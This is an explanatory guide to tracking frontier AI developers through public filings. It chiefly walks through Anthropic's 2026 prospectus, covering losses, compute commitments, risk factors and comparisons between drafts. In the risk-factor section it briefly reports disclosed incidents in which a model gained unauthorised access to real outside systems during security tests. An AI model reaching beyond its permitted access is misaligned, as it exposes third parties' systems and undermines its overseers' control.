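# Using mandatory public filings to track frontier AI developers

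## What AI developers must file, where and how soon

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Like other companies, they must submit documents to tax authorities, securities regulators, lobbying registers and courts. A filing is a document that a law, regulator or court requires and that outsiders can read in full or in part. People who track AI developers use filings to learn how much money a company loses, who can dismiss its directors, how much computing capacity it has promised to buy and which bills its lobbyists work on.

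Without filings, most of this would depend on what companies choose to announce or what people leak. For example, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI ended November with an annualised run rate of about $50 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, and OpenAI declined to comment on how it does the scaling. A hypothetical company might sell $3 billion in a quarter, with $1.1 billion of it in the last month and $50 million on its best day. It could report annualised revenue of $12 billion by multiplying the quarter by four, $13.2 billion by multiplying the month by twelve, or a little over $18 billion by multiplying the best day by 365. Audited accounts remove most of that freedom, because accounting standards determine when a sale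 counts as revenue and the accounts cover a fixed period.

### Mandatory and public are separate conditions

A company nearly always has to file because of something it does. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An organisation that claims exemption from US income tax must file a yearly return, usually Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A company that employs lobbyists must file quarterly reports. A lawsuit puts arguments and evidence on a court docket, the running list of everything the parties and the judge enter in a case.

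A US company worth hundreds of billions of dollars need not file accounts with the SEC if it sells no shares to the public and has fewer than 2,000 registered shareholders, including fewer than 500 who lack the wealth or credentials of an "accredited" investor. Staff who received their shares as pay do not count towards these limits.

A filing becomes public under a separate rule, and some filings have no such rule. For example, the IRS must keep companies' income tax returns secret, and judges sometimes seal court exhibits. For AI developers, the most important case at the moment is the draft prospectus. A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, may submit drafts to SEC staff confidentially and revise them over several rounds. JD Supra's *SEC expands confidential review of registration statements* explains that, as a condition, the company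 must publish the registration statement and every earlier submission at least 15 days before any road show, the tour on which executives present the shares to investors.

Until then, a reader learns very little. When Anthropic announced its confidential submission in June 2026, it gave no share count, price or accounts. It published the notice under Rule 135, which permits only a bare announcement. A freedom-of-information request is unlikely to reveal more, because SEC staff advise companies in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* to consider Rule 83, the procedure for asking the SEC to withhold a document from such requests.

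Once the drafts are public, readers can compare them to see what the company changed, which partly makes up for the wait. The SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies later, no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so the earliest date for its correspondence is mid-December.

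The SEC has widened this privilege since 2012, when, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025), it began accepting confidential drafts from smaller "emerging growth" companies. SEC staff extended it to all IPOs in 2017 and to more kinds of registration in March 2025. The 2025 change left the procedure for a first listing largely the same. An extension in September 2026 covers asset-backed securities (claims on pools of loans or leases) and does not affect a developer's own IPO.

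### How legal form decides what outsiders can see

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta have traded on stock exchanges for years. They file an annual report (10-K), three quarterly reports (10-Q) and a short notice (8-K) whenever certain important events occur. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported on 9 June that SpaceX would list that Thursday and that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft IPO filing, as Anthropic had a week earlier.

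A listed company must disclose its overall results, but not necessarily those of its AI work. Accounting rules require it to report results by the segments its managers use to run the business. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, is not such a segment, so its costs appear only within larger totals. How much outsiders can see of xAI likewise depends on how SpaceX defines its segments. Anthropic's prospectus is unusually valuable because the company does little besides AI, so its company-wide totals are close to the accounts of a frontier laboratory.

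OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork with the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Nearly six months later, Forlini wrote that the company planned to list sometime in 2027 and that its full results were still not public. The SEC document a private company is most likely to make public is Form D, a short notice that it has raised money from private investors. It gives the sum and the names of directors and executives, but no accounts. The rest of the public record on OpenAI comes from sources such as lawsuits, lobbying reports and the accounts of listed partners like Microsoft.

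The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that sits above the OpenAI business, must make its annual tax return public. The return covers the foundation's own income, spending, assets and executive pay, but it can't replace the accounts of the business, whose revenue differs from the foundation's by orders of magnitude.

A foreign company's filings depend on where it lists and where it has subsidiaries. If it lists in the United States, it may qualify as a "foreign private issuer", which must file an annual report on Form 20-F within four months of year-end but no quarterly 10-Q, as Linklaters' *SEC Proposes Allowing Optional Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* confirms. Many other countries require accounts only twice a year, according to the SEC passages summarised in Baker McKenzie's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Directors and officers of foreign private issuers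 have had to disclose their holdings and trades in the company's shares since 18 March 2026, under final rules reported in Perera's *SEC Issues Final Rules For Foreign Private Issuer Reporting* (2026).

A foreign developer with no US listing files in its home country, if it files at all. Britain requires every limited company to file accounts, even one wholly owned by a foreign parent. Google DeepMind's British company therefore publishes its own accounts, though Alphabet gives no such breakdown in the US. Accounts like these need careful reading, because much of a laboratory's reported revenue is payment from sister companies at a price the group sets for itself.

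### The main filings

The penalties below are maximums, and the prison terms require proof that the person acted knowingly or wilfully. EDGAR is the SEC's free online database. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday generally moves to the next working day.

| Filing | Who files | What is in it | Legal deadline | Free place to read it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
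| Form S-1 (prospectus) | A company about to sell shares to the public | Audited accounts, risk factors, main owners, important contracts | No fixed date; after a confidential draft, public at least 15 days before the road show | EDGAR | Investors can sue for their losses; 5 years' prison (Securities Act) |
| 10-K | Listed US companies | Audited annual accounts, risk factors, description of the business | 60 days after year-end for the largest; 75 or 90 for smaller and newly listed companies | EDGAR | 20 years' prison (Exchange Act) |
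| 10-Q | Listed US companies | Unaudited quarterly accounts and changes since the last report | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | EDGAR | As for the 10-K |
| 8-K | Listed US companies | One important event, such as an acquisition or a director's departure | Four business days after most events | EDGAR | As for the 10-K |
| Form D | Companies raising money privately under the SEC's Regulation D | Sum offered and sold, directors, executives | 15 days after the first sale | EDGAR | 5 years' prison (federal false-statements law) |
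| Form 990 | Tax-exempt organisations; private foundations file a variant, the 990-PF | Income, spending, assets, grants, top salaries, related organisations | 15th day of the fifth month after year-end; automatic six-month extension on request | IRS Tax Exempt Organization Search; ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer | 3 years' prison (tax code) |
| LD-2 | Lobbying firms, and employers of in-house lobbyists | Spending or fees, bills and subjects, bodies contacted | 20 days after the quarter ends | Senate and House lobbying databases | $200,000 civil fine; 5 years' prison if corrupt |
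| Election finance reports | Political committees; companies and executives appear as donors | Donations above $200, spending, debts | Varies by committee: often the 20th of each month, or the 15th after a quarter; 24 or 48 hours for late independent spending | Federal Election Commission website | Fines; 5 years' prison for large wilful violations |
| Federal contract records | The government agency, not the company | Supplier, money committed, contract ceiling, dates | Three business days after award; defence records appear after 90 days | USAspending | None specific to the record; false claims by a contractor cost triple damages |
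| Court dockets | Parties to the case, and the judge | Complaints, declarations, exhibits, rulings | Set by court rules and the judge; usually 21 days to answer a federal complaint | CourtListener's RECAP archive (the official system, PACER, charges by the page) | 5 years' prison for perjury; sanctions for lawyers |
| UK company accounts | Every UK limited company | Balance sheet, usually profit and loss; small companies may file less | Nine months after year-end for private companies, six for public ones | Companies House | 2 years' prison |

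The 60-day deadline in the 10-K row applies only to companies that have already been reporting for a year, so a newly listed company gets 90 days however large it is. If their financial years end in December, Anthropic's and SpaceX's first annual reports (10-K) are due on 31 March 2027. Part III of the 10-K, which covers directors, executive pay and share ownership, can be filed up to 120 days after year-end, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*.

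### Where the time goes

Lag is the time between an event and the day the public can read about it in a filing. Suppose a listed developer signs a large contract for computing capacity on 1 July and files no 8-K because it treats the contract as ordinary business. The reporting period ends 91 days later, on 30 September, and the company then has another 40 days, until 9 November, to file its quarterly report. EDGAR publishes the report almost at once, so if the company files on the last day, the lag is 131 days. If it had signed the contract on 30 September, the lag for the same report would have been 40 days.

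A listed company that cannot finish a report in time can use Rule 12b-25 to get an extra 15 calendar days for a 10-K or five for a 10-Q. It must file a public notice giving its reasons, and that notice is also worth reading. Companies avoid being late if they can, because they can lose access to Form S-3, a quick way to sell more shares. The SEC has called this "a disproportionately harsh consequence for a single untimely filing" (quoted by Maynard Nexsen) and proposes to forgive one report a year that is up to seven days late.

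Nonprofits use extensions more freely. A foundation with a calendar tax year must file its 2025 return by 15 May 2026, or by mid-November with an extension. A grant it made on 1 January 2025 can therefore legally go unreported for 684 days.

EDGAR publishes filings almost immediately after they are submitted, while the IRS can take months. Anyone can avoid the IRS delay by requesting recent returns directly from a tax-exempt organisation, which must provide copies, normally within 30 days of a written request. Defence contracts have the 90-day publication delay shown in the table.

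The last part of the lag is the time until somebody notices a filing, which the law does nothing to shorten. A passage about OpenAI in the notes to another company's accounts may be on EDGAR for weeks before anyone notices it. Free alerts and EDGAR's full-text search, which covers filings since 2001, make this the cheapest part of the lag to shorten. A later section covers how long the lags are in practice.

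### Quarterly reports may become optional

The SEC has required quarterly filings since 1970, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option for public companies*, but that may change. On 5 May 2026 the agency proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, a new Form 10-S, due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Any company that now files a 10-Q could choose this option, whatever its size, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), so Alphabet and Anthropic could too.

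Someone tracking developers would learn of the 1 July contract from the 10-K, around 1 March, after 243 days instead of 131. The SEC's answer, according to Baker McKenzie, is partly that other disclosure has grown since quarterly reports began: companies must now file more 8-Ks, faster, and must release important news to everyone at the same time. That answer works better for events than for totals, because a gradual rise in spending on computing would not necessarily require an 8-K.

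On 24 November 2026, while semi-annual reporting was still a proposal, four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

If the SEC adopts its proposal for optional semiannual reporting, companies would choose it by ticking a box on the cover of the 10-K or of a registration statement such as the S-1, according to Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues in *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10‑S*. If OpenAI lists after the rule takes effect, it might never file a 10-Q. The SEC has also proposed simplifying the size classes that determine filing deadlines, with comments due by 20 July 2026, according to Cooley's *June 2026 One-Minute Reads* (2026). Anyone using the table's 10-K and 10-Q rows in 2027 should first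 check that they are still current.

### Audited, sworn and merely reported figures

An audited figure has been tested by an independent accounting firm, which checks samples of transactions against contracts and bank records. The firm then gives an opinion on whether the statements as a whole are fair "in all material respects", where "material" means large enough to influence an investor. At a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, an error of a few million dollars can remain in the statements even if the auditor has done its job properly.

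The audit covers the annual financial statements and their notes, but not the rest of the 10-K or prospectus, where companies often put user numbers, run rates and gigawatts of planned capacity. Quarterly accounts get only a review, in which the auditor asks questions and looks for oddities but gives no opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Cozen O’Connor's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that half-yearly accounts would also get a review.

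A sworn figure is one that a named person has stated under penalty of perjury. Declarations in lawsuits belong here, and so does Form 990, which an officer signs on those terms. The oath adds personal risk. It does not add a check: nobody need have compared the number with the bank records, and an honest witness can be mistaken. Witnesses in a lawsuit also usually want one side to win. (The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify each 10-K and 10-Q too, with criminal penalties of their own, so those reports combine personal risk with an auditor's work.)

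Other figures are published without an outside check. An LD-2 gives a good-faith estimate of lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A contracting officer enters the value of a federal contract and sometimes gets it wrong. False statements can still bring penalties.

Forecasts deserve less trust than any of these, because a 1995 statute protects listed companies from most investor lawsuits over predictions that come with meaningful warnings. The protection does not cover forecasts made in an IPO.

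When two filings disagree, they often cover different periods or define terms differently, and a reader should rule that out before suspecting a false statement. If the gap remains, the audited figure is the better guide to a year's revenue or loss, but a sworn declaration can be more reliable on what was said at a board meeting, since no auditor was there.

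## Reading a developer's own prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is 318 pages long, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The risk factors, which warn investors of things that could harm the company, begin on page 26 of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), long before the accounts. It is better to read the accounts first, then the notes on commitments, and the risk factors last, because a warning about unused computers or lost customers is hard to weigh without knowing how much money is involved.

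### Finding every version

EDGAR's company search lists everything Anthropic has filed with the SEC. Searching by its company number, 2130357, is safer than searching by name, because investment funds with "Anthropic" in their names also file there. Each document has a code that shows its type. S-1 is the first public version of the prospectus, S-1/A is an amendment, DRS is a draft first submitted confidentially, and 424B4 is the final prospectus with the price. UPLOAD is a comment letter from the SEC, and CORRESP is the company's reply.

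The first public version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October, left the price and number of shares blank. A week later the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which included third-quarter results. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filled in the blanks with 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It was dated 10 November, 15 days after the first public version and therefore the earliest day a road show could begin. Nasdaq had approved the listing by 17 November, the date of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day Anthropic (2026) announced the final terms of 980 million shares at $83 each.

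At the middle of the first price range, Anthropic's own share of the sale would have brought in about $59.3 billion before fees. At the final terms, it brought in $79.4 billion. Anyone who read only the October version would have missed this increase, as well as a quarter in which the company returned to an operating loss.

### From an $80.7 billion loss to a $1.6 billion profit

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about three and a half times the total for 2025. For the same six months, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. These three results differ because each measure excludes costs that the one before it includes.

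| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −80.7 |
| Add back the rise in value of convertible notes | +72.4 |
| Add back everything else below the operating line | about +7.7 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 |
| Add back pay in shares and non-cash charitable donations | about +2.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | +1.6 |

(The column is out by $0.1 billion because of rounding.)

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares. If the share price rises to $50, the investor has a claim worth $5 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value must book a $4 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge arose this way, because its shares had become much more valuable.

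The charge matters to the company's other owners, who end up with a smaller part of it because the noteholders get shares worth far more than they lent. But the charge is almost no evidence of whether selling AI models is profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes effectively converted, which would mean that no charge of this size should recur. Some older loans remain. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of them because converting them would have taken it above its 12% ownership cap, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

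Nolan does not explain the $7.7 billion remainder in the third row. The income statement lists such items between operating loss and net loss, where companies report interest, tax and changes in the value of other financial instruments. The amount is eleven times the operating loss, so a careful reader would look it up before publishing the table.

The operating loss leaves out financing and tax but counts the cost of running the business, including shares given to staff as pay. The adjusted figure also leaves out that share-based pay. Accounting standards do not define adjusted profit, so each company chooses what to exclude. The SEC requires companies to include a table reconciling their adjusted figure with the nearest standard measure. Leaving out share-based pay is the most debatable choice, because Anthropic would presumably have to pay its staff more cash if it stopped giving them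 shares.

Half-year totals can also hide a change from loss to profit between quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11,555 million and operating profit of $974 million. Subtracting these from the half-year totals leaves first-quarter revenue of $4,731 million and an operating loss of $1,667 million. As a check, applying Nolan's adjusted margins of minus 13% and then plus 19% to the quarterly revenues gives an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion followed by an adjusted profit of $2.2 billion, which together give the reported $1.6 billion.

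The improvement ended in the third quarter, when Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16,956 million. Rijo notes that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted measure still includes the cost of the rented capacity, which Anthropic had to pay for.

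Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion since it was founded and still has $131 billion. The 2026 interim figures are unaudited, unlike the full-year figures.

### Compute cost as a share of revenue

Compute is a frontier developer's largest cost, and its ratio to revenue shows whether sales are catching up with it. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Forlini gives $5.6 billion of compute against $11.6 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, which is 48%. If compute was 55% of revenue for the half-year, it came to about $9.0 billion. Subtracting the second quarter leaves about $3.4 billion for the first, or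 roughly 70% of that quarter's revenue.

Zinner notes that Anthropic attributes the fall in capacity costs as a share of revenue to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. Between the two half-years, capacity costs rose almost fourfold, from about $2.4 billion to $9.0 billion, while revenue rose more than thirteenfold. In the third quarter, Anthropic ran short of capacity, and what it rented at short notice cost 29% of revenue, excluding its long-term contracts.

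These ratios depend on what counts as compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The total is $12.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, which is inconsistent with the 55% figure. Perhaps the $9.7 billion includes other research costs, such as salaries. Whatever the reason, a quarterly series should not mix the two definitions.

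### Why one filing gave so many commitment totals

A compute commitment is a contractual promise to pay for future computing capacity. Most of Anthropic's commitments do not appear on its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, so readers have to look for them in the notes to the accounts and the discussion of cash needs.

Accounting rules treat a contract as a lease if it gives the customer control of particular equipment or buildings for a period. The lease becomes a debt on the customer's balance sheet only when that period starts. A contract for a service, such as cloud computing from whichever machines the supplier chooses, does not become a debt until the supplier delivers. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4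 Billion* (2026). It had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the preceding six months.

The table below combines details from Zinner, Forlini and Kahn. The last column describes the commercial form of each contract, but a cloud contract that reserves particular machines may appear in the accounts partly as a lease.

| Supplier | Amount in the October filing | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? | Lease or service |
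|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $114.5 billion minimum | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | Cloud service |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion minimum | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | Cloud service |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion minimum | To May 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity never delivered | Cloud service |
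| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 | Capacity on SpaceX's Nvidia chips |
| Nscale, Lambda and others | About $85 billion (by subtraction) | Varies | Check each contract | Cloud service |
| Google and others, for capacity on Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payment depends on delivery, price and conditions | Check the contract |
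| Partners in Anthropic Direct, its plan for data centres of its own | $125.2 billion of rent | Five-year leases | Check each lease | Lease |

Journalists and analysts added up different rows. Forlini reported $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027. Adding the TPU capacity gives the article's figure of $542–567 billion. Forlini also wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, which is doubtful because a company is unlikely to sign contracts with a whole set of suppliers on New Year's Eve. That date is the last day of Anthropic's financial year, and notes of this kind usually count contracts up to or from the year's end.

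Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, of which Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft account for $389.9 billion. Kahn's higher total of "as much as $750 billion" matches the sum of those purchases, the rent for Anthropic Direct and the top of the TPU estimate. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, as did Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, preferred $441 billion. A figure of $630 billion also circulated.

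Finding a combination of components that matches one of these last totals is weak evidence of what the analyst counted, because there are so many components that some combination will come near almost any total. The leases that had not started plus the SpaceXAI contract make $441.9 billion. Google, the Anthropic Direct rent and Kahn's four largest suppliers make $629.6 billion, but that counts Google twice. At least two sums come close to $800 billion. It is safer to quote a total only if its author lists the parts.

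The draft that leaked in September gave a total of $518 billion. Anthropic kept signing contracts after that. Its deals with SpaceX ran from May to October, and it began committing to Anthropic Direct around 30 September, so some of the gap between that figure and the later totals is probably real growth.

The October filing left the total in its table of contracts blank. Rijo found it in Amendment No. 1, which lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Zinner notes that the company excluded the TPU estimate from the table in October. If the latest total also excludes it, the full sum is above $1 trillion.

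The right total depends on whether the reader wants to know what Anthropic must pay or how much capacity it hopes to use. The contract minimums are owed even if Anthropic leaves computers idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds them up from the amended filing: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, or $276.2 billion together. That is a floor, since other contracts may also be firm. A total for the capacity Anthropic hopes to use would also include SpaceXAI and the TPUs, but it would reflect plans more than obligations.

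The timing of Anthropic's payment commitments matters as much as their total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The 12-month figure is slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter pace, which would be $67.8 billion. Anthropic can probably manage this for a while, given its cash and its growth. But its customers have committed to much less than it has. They had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services as of June, according to Kahn, and many can reduce their use or leave at short notice.

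Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic or own part of it. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to Zinner, Google's financing depends partly on revenue targets, and Amazon's arrives in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute milestones. A reader who subtracts the financing from the commitments would therefore be treating conditional money as certain. Most of it would also have to be repaid or exchanged for shares.

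### What the risk factors disclose

About 94 pages of the October filing are risk factors. Mowshowitz complains that prospectuses are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but says some parts still matter. The useful parts tend to give a number or describe a past event.

According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed safety incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It described these as past events, which is more informative than a warning that they might happen.

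Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On the $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the estimate covers customers who broke either usage policies or commercial terms, so a company that resold access without permission might count alongside one that used Claude for fraud. All of a flagged customer's spending may count too, including its legitimate use. The estimate cannot include rule-breaking that Anthropic has not found. It does show that stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic revenue, and the company warned investors that enforcement could slow its growth.

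Customer concentration figures also need careful reading. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, while nearly half of revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 25% must refer to the customers who buy through the marketplaces, because if the marketplaces themselves counted as customers, the top five would have provided nearly half of revenue or more. Anthropic therefore depends more on these three competitors to distribute its products than the top-five figure suggests.

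Amendment No. 1 added a warning about AI research. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. The statement is vague about the date, but Anthropic has defined the threshold, so outsiders can later ask whether the company met it and what it did next.

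The prospectus is much less specific about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Nolan quotes a warning of "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions the subject only briefly and in the passive voice, and accuses it of playing down the danger and what it would give up for safety.

### How much weight boilerplate can bear

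The law explains both the useful disclosures and the padding. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They can do so without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule behind investor lawsuits over 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and contrasted that rule with Section 11, which does cover omissions. A developer therefore has a stronger legal reason to be complete in its prospectus than in later reports.

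A company can also be sued for presenting a past event as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by investors who said that Alphabet had kept warning of possible security failures without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its social network, Google+. Lawyers advising Anthropic on how to describe unauthorised access by its models would have known of such cases.

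The same liability encourages companies to list everything, because a missing warning may cost them billions and an unnecessary one costs nothing. A warning about existential risk is therefore poor evidence of how worried the company's leaders are. A short warning isn't strong evidence that they are unworried either, since securities lawyers edit such passages with investors' losses in mind, and extinction is unlike the losses they usually consider.

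Research on annual reports suggests that the risk factors companies disclose are informative, but more so when they are specific. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the text into account. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies named particular people, places, dates and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific texts. Neither paper tested whether risk factors help outsiders judge the safety of a technology, and share prices may be a bad guide to that.

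A quick way to read 94 pages is to search for digits, the phrases "have experienced" and "in the past", and the names of the company's own products and policies. This will miss some things, but it would probably have found the incidents, the 5% to 7% and the new warning about AI research within minutes.

### How SpaceX and two Chinese developers compare

Anthropic rents nearly everything, so its accounts look different from those of a developer that builds its own data centres. According to SpaceX's prospectus for its June 2026 listing, its AI segment, which contains xAI, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and had capital spending of $12.7 billion. Capital spending pays for assets that last, such as buildings and chips, and reduces profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years the company uses them. If the $12.7 billion of assets lasted five years on average, they would add about $2.5 billion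 a year to costs.

Adding the loss and the capital spending to get $19.1 billion of "money burned" would be a mistake, because the loss already includes depreciation on earlier purchases. Comparing the segment's loss with Anthropic's net loss would be a worse mistake, because a segment result normally excludes financing items like the revaluation of notes. Anthropic's operating loss is the closer match. The segment may also include the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025, so the segment's loss is not necessarily the cost of building Grok, xAI's chatbot.

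Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses are free to read on the Hong Kong exchange's HKEXnews site. Zhipu reported revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 (roughly $43 million) and a loss of almost 3 billion yuan. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and a loss of $512 million, or $186 million on an adjusted basis.

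Most of the gap between MiniMax's two losses has the same cause as Anthropic's $72.4 billion. International accounting standards often treat preferred shares as debt if investors can redeem them, so MiniMax booked a loss when those shares rose in value. American standards usually don't require this charge on preferred shares, but they do require it on some convertible notes. When comparing American and Chinese developers, it is better to start from operating results and check what each company has adjusted. The difference in scale also makes comparison harder. In the same nine months, Anthropic's revenue was about $2.6 billion, nearly fifty times MiniMax's.

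### Comparing drafts

Once a company has published several versions of its prospectus, a reader can find the differences by saving each version as plain text, removing page numbers and line breaks, and running the files through a comparison tool such as the one in Microsoft Word or the free program diff. Without the cleaning, trivial changes make the important ones hard to find. For example, the risk factors in Anthropic's four versions start on pages 26, 27, 29 and 30, a shift that would alter every later page reference.

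Even the cover pages are worth comparing between versions. In October Anthropic planned to authorise a class of shares for employees "upon the completion" of the offering, but a week later it changed the timing to "immediately prior to" the offering. Many such edits are routine legal changes, so changes to numbers usually deserve attention first. The minimum for Google rose by $6.8 billion in that same week, and a tracker based on announcements could easily have missed it. Exhibits must be compared separately because companies file contracts and charters as separate documents. Rijo notes that Anthropic refiled four exhibits with Amendment No. 1, including its certificate of incorporation.

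There is evidence that this tedious work is worthwhile. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that US companies that substantially changed the wording of successive annual and quarterly reports went on to have lower share returns than those that did not. Changes to risk factors were especially informative. Investors hardly reacted when the reports came out, apparently because few of them had compared the texts. These findings may not apply to drafts of one prospectus written weeks apart, since some edits are made only to answer questions from the SEC.

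Deletions are the hardest changes to interpret. One draft of Anthropic's prospectus included a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, the unit of electrical power developers use to describe the size of data centres. A later version omitted it. Anthropic may have removed the figure because it was wrong, out of date, commercially sensitive or confusing to the SEC's staff. The reason may become clear when the comment letters are published. Until then, readers can check what a figure of that size could cover.

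Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre costs $50–60 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's chips and related equipment. That is $50–60 million per megawatt, so $2.7 million is about a twentieth of what it costs to build and equip a megawatt, and cannot be the full construction cost.

The $2.7 million cannot be the full yearly cost either, because $35 million of chips spread over five years costs $7 million a year. It is implausibly high as a monthly figure, since it would come to $32 million a year, nearly enough to replace all the chips annually.

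A yearly charge that covers the building and its electricity, but not the chips, fits much better. Without Nvidia's part, Huang's figures come to $15–25 million per megawatt. A landlord who spends $20 million on one megawatt and wants an 8% return over 20 years must charge about $2.04 million a year. Running that megawatt all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.61 million for electricity, for a total of about $2.65 million.

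The close match is partly luck, since a different return or electricity price would change the result by several hundred thousand dollars. The conclusion that the figure excludes chips is more reliable. Multiplying the figure by a gigawatt to estimate Anthropic's yearly compute bill would give $2.7 billion and omit about $7 billion for chips.

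## Estimating a private developer's finances from other companies' accounts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot read its accounts as they can Anthropic's. But Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and sells it computing capacity, and Microsoft has to report on both. A careful reader can use Microsoft's figures to estimate OpenAI's.

Similar information is available about other private developers. Their listed shareholders report what their stakes gained or lost, and their listed suppliers report sales, unpaid bills and signed orders. Customers' filings are usually less useful, because spending on AI models is rarely large enough to be reported separately. A software company may still name the developer in its risk factors as a supplier it depends on.

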